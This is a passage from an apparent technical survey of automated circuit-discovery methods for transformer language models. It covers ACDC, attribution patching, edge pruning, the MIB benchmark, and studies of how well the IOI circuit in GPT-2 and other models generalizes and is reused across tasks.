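| Compiled: reverse a list | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

The last two rows concern toy transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. The program determines each model's circuit, so the circuits are known with certainty. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used activations from corrupted inputs, although these worked better in the language models. Even those results required scrambling the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depends only on position.

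On the greater-than task with corrupted prompts, the probability difference did no better than guessing across all thresholds, yet the run with 68 edges used this metric at one particular threshold. That run shows what ACDC can find with suitable settings, but a researcher studying a new behaviour would not know which settings to choose.

Conmy and colleagues doubted the accuracy of the published circuits they used to score search methods. The researchers who found those circuits had often said their understanding was incomplete, so the circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to reconstruct the edges from a diagram of head classes, joining every head in one class to every head in the next. This gave 1,041 edges, and the reconstructed circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.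 A method that found a better circuit would score lower for differing from this one.

They therefore added two tests that need no published circuit. The first used repeated sequences in a two-layer model to compare how closely each method's subgraph matched the full model for a given number of edges. ACDC had a slight advantage above 20 edges. For the second, they shuffled the model's weights, which destroys the behaviour, and ran the methods again. All the methods did worse, as they should, but HISP and SP could still partly reproduce the behaviour when they replaced activations with zeros, so they are more likely to find circuits that do not exist.

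### What ACDC misses

When ACDC was set to maximise the logit difference on IOI, it never found the circuit's negative heads, because removing them increases that difference. With KL divergence as the metric, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a subgraph of 443 edges that also contained heads the IOI paper does not mention.

A related problem is that maximising a task metric can produce a subgraph that does the task better than the full model. Some subgraphs for IOI reached logit differences above 15. Having ACDC match the model's logit difference did not solve this. In one early run, the difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 as ACDC removed edges, and the same component could look useful or harmful depending on when ACDC tested it. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they had tried.

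### Estimating all edges at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all edges together. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v

Here z_u is u's output on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted one, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the metric L with respect to v's input, or how fast L changes as that input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change in input gives the exact change in L if L varies linearly between the two values. Getting these numbers for every edge takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training.

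Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all edges with this formula and kept those with the largest absolute values, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP had the highest AUC on two of three tasks when judged against the published circuits. It cannot use the KL divergence as its metric because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

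EAP's estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. Evidently, a rough estimate can still put most of the important edges near the top of the ranking. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on what was left, and recommended this combination.

The straight-line approximation is badly wrong where the metric is flat at the original prompt but changes further away. Suppose a component outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the outputs of two heads and both are 1. A small change to either has no effect, so the formula gives both edges a score of zero, even though the component's output drops from 1 to 0 if both heads output 0.

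*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. The method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), usually takes five steps. In the example above, a and b rise together from 0 to 1, and the gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the last three, so each edge gets a score of 0.4 instead of zero. The method also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero at the intermediate points. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the same kind of estimate.

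On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP when both used the task metric. The gap was largest where EAP failed outright. On the task of choosing between "is" and "are", EAP's circuit reproduced none of the model's behaviour until it contained 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP often selected a head's outgoing edges but none of its incoming ones, so the head received only corrupted input. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while edges chosen by actual patching soon exceeded 0.8.

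These failures also cast doubt on scoring a circuit by its overlap with a published one, because EAP's circuits had shared most of their components with the published circuits. Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap cannot replace a test of faithfulness. They also found that the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A few connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, matter much more than others, but counting shared parts gives them all equal weight.

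### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP both judge edges one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimised all of them together. Every edge has a mask value z between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets a blend of the sender's two outputs:

z · (original) + (1 − z) · (corrupted)

Gradient descent adjusts a mask on each edge to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty reduces the number of edges. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Subnetwork probing is similar but masks components instead of edges.

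The table compares the methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates, with each method removing 96.6% of the edges. ACDC's own experiments used a single template.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

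A circuit that chose randomly between the two names would have a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC did worse than random guessing here. The three methods were much closer on the single-template version. ACDC's results on one sentence pattern therefore poorly predicted how it would do on varied text.

Edge pruning also recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly, but with zero ablation, where ACDC had succeeded too. Its main advantage is that it scales to large models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87%, compared with 89%. The two circuits shared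 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

The search used 32 high-end graphics processors and left more than a thousand edges to explain. Understanding the edges, rather than finding them, was now the bottleneck, and the researchers examined only a small region of the circuit by hand.

### A shared benchmark

By 2025 there were many search methods, and most papers tested them in their own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Anyone can submit circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private examples, which for IOI contain names and objects absent from the public data.

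The benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes, so that the choice of a threshold does not decide the result. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Let C_k be the circuit that may use a share k of the edges. The benchmark then calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

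A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well. A CMD (circuit-model distance) near zero means that they behave like the model, including the effects of components that hurt its answers, such as the negative heads that ACDC kept missing. A method can leave these heads out and get a good CPR, but it needs them for a good CMD.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average. Patching every edge exactly, which EAP-IG only approximates, was sometimes much worse. They also trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified, so they knew which edges were correct. On this model, exact patching had an AUC of only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. The best method, a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations instead of inputs, reached 0.81. Exact patching may have done worse partly because it used fewer examples. It also tests each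 edge with all the others intact, and the results can poorly predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams that tried to improve on these results. The table gives CMD scores as of November 2025; lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
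|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

Nikankin and colleagues' "stable edges" method recalculates EAP-IG scores on resampled data and discards edges whose effect changes sign. It was among the best on CMD for most tasks. Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble averages three versions of EAP with a form of edge pruning, and had the highest CPR on all three task-model combinations the team entered. The third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked for GPT-2 small but failed on the same task in Qwen.

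The methods have little room to improve on IOI, and differences of 0.01 are a weak basis for preferring one over another. The multiple-choice results separate the methods more clearly and show that a method can do well on IOI but badly on another task.

### Search policies and toolkits

All these methods search from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one reusable policy. The policy takes a graph of GPT-2 small as input and removes edges in batches. Training rewards small circuits and penalises faithfulness below a target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstrings), then applied it to seven others without further training. Its circuits for those seven had a faithfulness between 0.83 and 1.00 on a scale based on KL divergence.

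The policy did not beat a fresh search. Khadka compared the methods on ten behaviours with a target faithfulness of 0.9, after training the policy further on the seven new ones. ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten. For IOI, ACDC kept 211 edges and used about 11,900 runs of the model, while the policy kept 1,123 edges and used about 2,500 runs. The policy's count excludes about 600,000 runs for its original training and 40,000 for adapting it to each new behaviour.

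Some of the credit also belongs to EAP-IG, which first reduced the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000. The policy still contributed, since on nine of the ten behaviours its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges. Khadka reports that the circuits contained nearly all the heads and MLPs that earlier studies had named. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit with several hundred edges can include a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLPs.

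A further, practical obstacle is that each method comes with its own code, data format and choice of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library of thirteen search algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. The library applies six checks to a circuit instead of reporting a single score, and passes the result to tools for pruning or editing the model. It can also use templates to build corrupted prompts from a user's own data. The lack of such prompts is one reason most circuit searches have used the same few tasks. Seven of the thirteen algorithms are still labelled "research", meaning that Seth and colleagues have validated them only on IOI in GPT-2.

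### Language models as circuit researchers

Researchers have begun to use language models for the next step, explaining the edges a search has found. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, including IOI and greater-than, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, apply the logit lens and write its own test prompts, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

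The agent came fairly close to the human explanations, but so did a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered in one go. One possible reason is that Claude already knew the IOI circuit. When the researchers asked what it knew about the circuit, without any experiments, it listed the head classes with their layer and head numbers. It correctly identified the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, although it also put a previous-token head, 2.2, among the duplicate-token heads. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

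Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was not simply reciting the paper from memory. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it was filling the gaps from memory.

Grading agents against published explanations could also penalize correct answers, as it would have for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. An earlier study had labelled this head a previous-token head in its IOI circuit, but the agent described it differently. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

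Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured this for every pair of heads in five of the circuits, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how well it put interchangeable heads together. The human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. For a circuit in GPT-2 medium that names the colours of objects, the human grouping scored only 0.02. On this test alone, the low score could mean either that the published groups are wrong or that heads with the same job use different internal formats, in which case exchanging their weights would break the model anyway.

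## Whether the IOI circuit holds when the sentence changes

A circuit that discards any repeated name should fail when a sentence repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested such sentences only on the full model, which usually still preferred the right name.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well. They generated 200 prompts of each of three kinds, described here for a sentence whose right answer is "Mary":

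- Base: an ordinary IOI sentence, in which only "John" occurs twice.
- DoubleIO: the same sentence with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink.
- TripleIO: a further insertion, "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times.

| Prompts | Logit difference, original circuit | Logit difference, full model | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
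| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of "Mary" make the task harder for the model. Its logit difference falls from 2.118 to 1.227, which lowers "Mary"'s share of the two names' combined probability from about 89% to about 77%. The circuit's performance hardly drops. It does much better than the model it is meant to explain, even though these sentences were expected to make the circuit fail.

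### S2 hacking

The circuit's advantage comes from how researchers run it in isolation. The original circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. Its duplicate-token and induction heads act only at the second "John", because the original sentences repeat no other name. In a DoubleIO sentence, the same heads also respond to the second "Mary", but mean ablation replaces their output there with an average. This removes the information that "Mary" occurs twice but not that "John" does. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", which is always the wrong answer.

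Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. They traced it by comparing each head's attention in the circuit and in the full model. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also treat the two names about equally in the full model but favour "John" in the circuit.

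S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 and induction head 6.9 strongly favour "John" in the full model too, which may be why the model usually still gets the answer right.

### New circuits for the repeated names

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and earlier heads, and no new name movers. The original circuit lacked only the connections that carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary". Adding 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO, and 20 for TripleIO, lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the model's. The added edges cause the S-inhibition heads to partly suppress "Mary" as well, which makes the circuit worse at the task but more like the model.

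The new circuits contain all 26 heads of the original, and 92% and 85% of their edges come from it. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The path patching supports this for the heads, since the model uses the same ones when both names are repeated. The edge percentages are weaker evidence because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the original.

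The circuit's high scores on the new prompts are a side effect of the ablation, so they are no evidence that the circuit still holds. The ratios of 1.285 and 2.586 show that the original circuit, with its original connections, does not describe what the model does on these prompts.

It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when the right name came first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggested that previous-token head 2.2 is responsible for the choice, because it attends mostly to whichever name comes first. But when the right name comes first, this attention should strengthen the signal that the name is repeated, which would make the model do worse rather than better.

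### Testing circuits on other kinds of sentence

Repeating a name is only one way to change the sentence. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven sets of IOI prompts and ran the automated search EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each set. They kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small, and tested each circuit on 200 prompts from another set. The sets included these variants:

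- Name order: the right name comes first ("Mary and John … John") or second ("John and Mary … John").
- Passive: the second clause becomes "John was given drink by".
- Three people: three friends go to the store, two of them give a drink, and the right answer is the third.
- Extra mention: a DoubleIO sentence in which Mary "was talking on the phone".
- Letters: "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names, and the prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person".

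The table gives the results for GPT-2 small. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs the same as the full model, and 0 means it performs the same as a fully ablated one. The number in brackets is the faithfulness of the circuit found on the same set it was tested on.

| Sets A and B | A's circuit tested on B | B's circuit tested on A |
|---|---|---|
| Right name first / right name second | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.59) |
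| Right name first / passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.35 (0.59) |
| Right name second / passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.85) |
| Two people / three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.73) |
| Two people / extra mention | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.73) |
| Three people / extra mention | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.37 (0.56) |
| Names / letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit performed worse than the set's own circuit by more than the noise they estimated from resampling the test prompts. By this standard, six of the seven pairs transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither.

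The circuit found on sentences with the right name second did at least as well as the circuit found on each set for four of the six other sets, and fell short by only 0.04 and 0.06 on the other two. On passive sentences, it scored 0.85, while the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.52. One circuit of this size can therefore cover all seven sets about as well as seven separate circuits. The six one-way results do not necessarily mean that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms, because in some cases the search may have returned a poor circuit.

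The results for the extra mention also fit those of Nainani and colleagues. The circuit found on ordinary sentences scored 0.61 on the DoubleIO sentences, so, unlike the original circuit, it did not outperform the model. Its edges apply at every token position, and the comparison sentences used for ablation keep the second "Mary", so the ablation probably cannot hide that repetition in the same way. When Rai and colleagues measured each edge's effect by patching instead of estimating it, each of the two circuits scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the other's sentences, which supports the view that the model reuses the same parts.

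The letters are better evidence for a different mechanism. GPT-2 small got 99.8% of these prompts right, yet neither circuit transferred well, and actual patching gave the same result. The two circuits shared 30% of all the edges in either, compared with 58% for two circuits found on separate halves of the same set. Transfer with the letters also failed in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But this variant changes more than the vocabulary. The last word before the answer is "Person", which has already occurred three times, so induction heads could attend to what followed it before.

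#### Other tasks and models

Rai and colleagues ran the same test on three more tasks. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list of names. The third task is addition. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen, leaving out tasks that a model could not do.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
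|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The overall figure, 43 of 136, mostly reflects entity binding, because 101 of the pairs come from that task. Transfer in entity binding depended on the answer's position in the list. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the last box. A circuit found on questions about the last box scored 0.93 on them. In sequence completion, every pair transferred. How far a circuit generalizes therefore depends on the task and cannot be predicted from a high score on the original prompts.

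### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A circuit search averages each edge's score over all the prompts, so it returns a single circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. For GPT-2 small, they combined IOI prompts with repeated lists of names and again kept 5% of the edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on repeated lists |
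|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The list circuit did worse on IOI than no circuit at all, but the circuit found on the mixture did as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 39% were shared with the IOI circuit only, 32% with the list circuit only, 27% with both and 2% with neither. It is therefore mostly two circuits joined together, which its faithfulness does not show.

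The result was similar for less closely related tasks. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Blending does not always occur, though, since the mixed circuit found with EAP, a simpler search method, scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

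Rai and colleagues proposed grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs of prompt types where neither circuit transferred to the other type, this grouping mostly separated the two types. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were no more consistent in structure than circuits from random groups, so the method is useful mainly where the differences are large.

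### A separate circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging altogether. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt and needs no comparison sentence. It starts from the score that determines how strongly a head at position d attends to position s:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

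x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, and each pair has a strength σ_k. An earlier component can influence the score only through the part of its output that lies along one of these directions. Franco and colleagues call this part a signal. They remove the signals one by one, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to s falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method then repeats this for the heads that produced them.

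The researchers applied this method to 3,000 sentences, made from the 15 original IOI templates in both name orders, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording rather than the name order. The larger Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. In general, the groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads and MLPs were involved, so much of the variation is in what the components pass to each other.

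In GPT-2, the effect of name order is clearest in name mover 9.9. This head appears in the typical circuits for both name orders, but the signals that reach its query point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated description calls "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, it cannot be the second item, and the circuit relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

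The position signal, which mattered more than the identity of the repeated name, may partly encode a name's place in a pair. The traces also cast doubt on the assumption that the name movers' keys at the right name contain little information about the task, since the text up to "Kelly" is enough for the model to identify it as the second of two names. Finally, the traces suggest a role for five MLPs that the original study left unexplained. These MLPs mark the right name as a proper noun, which helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it.

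The groups are better supported than the explanations. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that passed a statistical test for fitting the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The comparison of the two name orders also uses just one typical prompt for each. Still, all three studies found, using different methods, that name order matters in GPT-2 small. The original dataset mixed both orders, so the circuit and its 87% faithfulness are averages over prompts that the model handles somewhat differently.

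Pythia can solve the task in nearly the same way for sentences in separate groups. Franco and colleagues compared two of its groups, for sentences with "working at" and "commuting to". The circuits were nearly the same, but in the "commuting to" circuit, head 4.5 also acted on the final "to". Those sentences contain "to" twice, so the model may need an extra step to tell the two apart.

### The same task in four languages

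Translating an IOI sentence changes its words but not the task. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced how mGPT, a multilingual model, processed them. Most of the same heads and MLPs took part in every language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. The same components therefore carry some signals that work across languages and others that are specific to one. Gemma-2 2B also used largely the same components across languages, but its circuits grouped by language and not by name order.

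Spanish and Portuguese circuits were more mixed together than those of the other languages. Across the six language pairs, the distance between circuits in mGPT correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with how distantly related the languages are (0.88). The correlations in Gemma were similar. Franco and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It is weak evidence for a general rule because there are only six pairs, drawn from four European languages, three of them closely related.

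### One noun that changes the answer

Even a change that has nothing to do with the names can affect GPT-2's answer. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and found that it answered 239 correctly, or 79.7%. They describe this as in line with the original study's 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" scored higher than "John", even if some other word scored higher than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence and required its first word to be the right name, so "gave a drink to the" counted as a failure. The lower score on this stricter test is unsurprising, because the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

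Most of the failures came from one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the person gave away "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 for the other seven objects. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five randomly generated sets of prompts. This may be because "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, the model may still prefer "Mary" to "John", and the failure would not show up in the original metric. The IOI circuit explains only that preference, so it could hold in these sentences without explaining which word the model produces.

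Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But when they removed this feature from the residual stream, accuracy on the prompts with "the keys" fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four sets of prompts, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure.

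## Whether the same parts appear in other tasks and larger models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the heads of the IOI circuit do similar work in a different task. Changes of wording and language, by contrast, test whether a circuit holds within one task. In what they call the most pessimistic case, a language model would use a separate circuit for every task. Researchers could then describe many circuits and still not know what to expect from the next task, and the complete list would be about as complicated as the model itself.

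### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, because GPT-2 small did badly on the paper's second task, Colored Objects. The IOI circuit therefore had to be found again in the larger model. Path patching revealed the same classes of heads in the same order, including three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and several mover heads, such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every IOI sentence tested.

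The replication shows that the main steps carry over to GPT-2 medium, where a first look by Wang and colleagues had suggested more complex behaviour. Like the original study, the replication covers only attention heads. One difference is that negative head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, whereas the negative heads of GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right one. Head 19.1 contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Its queries depend mostly on different heads from those that guide the mover heads, so the two kinds of head can attend to different names.

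### Naming the colour of an object

In the second task, the model sees one worked example, then reads a list of three coloured objects, such as a green mug, a red ball and a black pen, and must name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Merullo and colleagues traced the computation back from the output and found these steps:

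1. At the second "ball", duplicate-token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 find the earlier mention.
2. At the end of the prompt, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend to the second "ball" and copy information about it. Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherers.
3. Mover heads use this information to attend to "red" and copy it.

When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

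The comparison of the two circuits used the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, a total of 32 heads across both tasks. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. Only the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit uses the three inhibition heads and the negative head, and only the colour task's circuit uses the three content gatherers. Both circuits detect a repetition and use it to direct the mover heads, but the repetition marks the name to avoid in IOI and the object to look up in the colour task.

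The 78% figure depends on the 2% cutoff, which the researchers chose because it was just wide enough to include the parts they had identified in both circuits. They also picked the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the figure is probably close to the best case.

#### Adjusting four heads

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their output with output from another prompt slightly improved the logit difference. Head 19.1 is nearly inactive and puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt.

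Merullo and colleagues therefore made these four heads behave as they do in IOI by forcing each one, at the end of the prompt, to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment caused no new errors, but the higher accuracy is weak evidence because the experimenters used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help.

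The effects on other heads are more informative. In IOI, the inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend. If they do the same in the colour task, the mover heads should now attend less to the wrong colours, even though the experimenters did not adjust them. On the 496 prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the unadjusted heads, those that gained most tended to be the ones that mattered most in the original path patching (a rank correlation of 0.69).

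The heads therefore responded to the intervention as expected from the IOI circuit, even though the task had different words and structure. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and mover heads is a reusable part of GPT-2 medium, but it does not explain why the model fails to use the connection without intervention. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, finish too late to guide inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

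#### Tasks that share little

A high overlap between two tasks' circuits would be uninformative if every pair of tasks had one, so Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 medium, one for the greater-than task and one for naming a country's capital.

| Circuit | Shared with IOI | Shared with the colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than (18 components) | 3 | 4 |
| Capitals (16 components) | 4 | 4 |

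Greater-than shares three components with IOI, all of them induction heads, which one would expect to find in many tasks. The overlap between the two circuits is only about 7% if calculated like the 78%, by dividing the number of shared components by the number in either circuit. In greater-than, MLPs do most of the comparison, as they do in GPT-2 small. The capitals circuit starts differently from the others, with early MLPs that process the country's name, but four of its seven mover heads are the same.

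Overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each of the two main tasks. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top IOI heads played the same role in the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover, though they were not among the most important heads there. The analysis was preliminary and covered only the last step. It suggests that larger models have more heads of each kind, so researchers can use a known circuit to predict which kinds of head they will find, but not which individual heads.

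### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues looked for the same distinction between kinds of head and individual heads over the course of a model's training. They used Pythia, a family of models with 154 checkpoints each, saved over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks: IOI, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" after a name, and choosing "is" or "are" after a subject. For the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG at each checkpoint and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

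The parts appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads after about 2 billion tokens of training and name movers after 2 to 8 billion, at about the time the models learned the tasks. Larger models did not always learn faster. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved about as slowly as the model with 160 million.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 lost the ability to promote the next item in a sequence, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance hardly changed, because other heads took over their roles.

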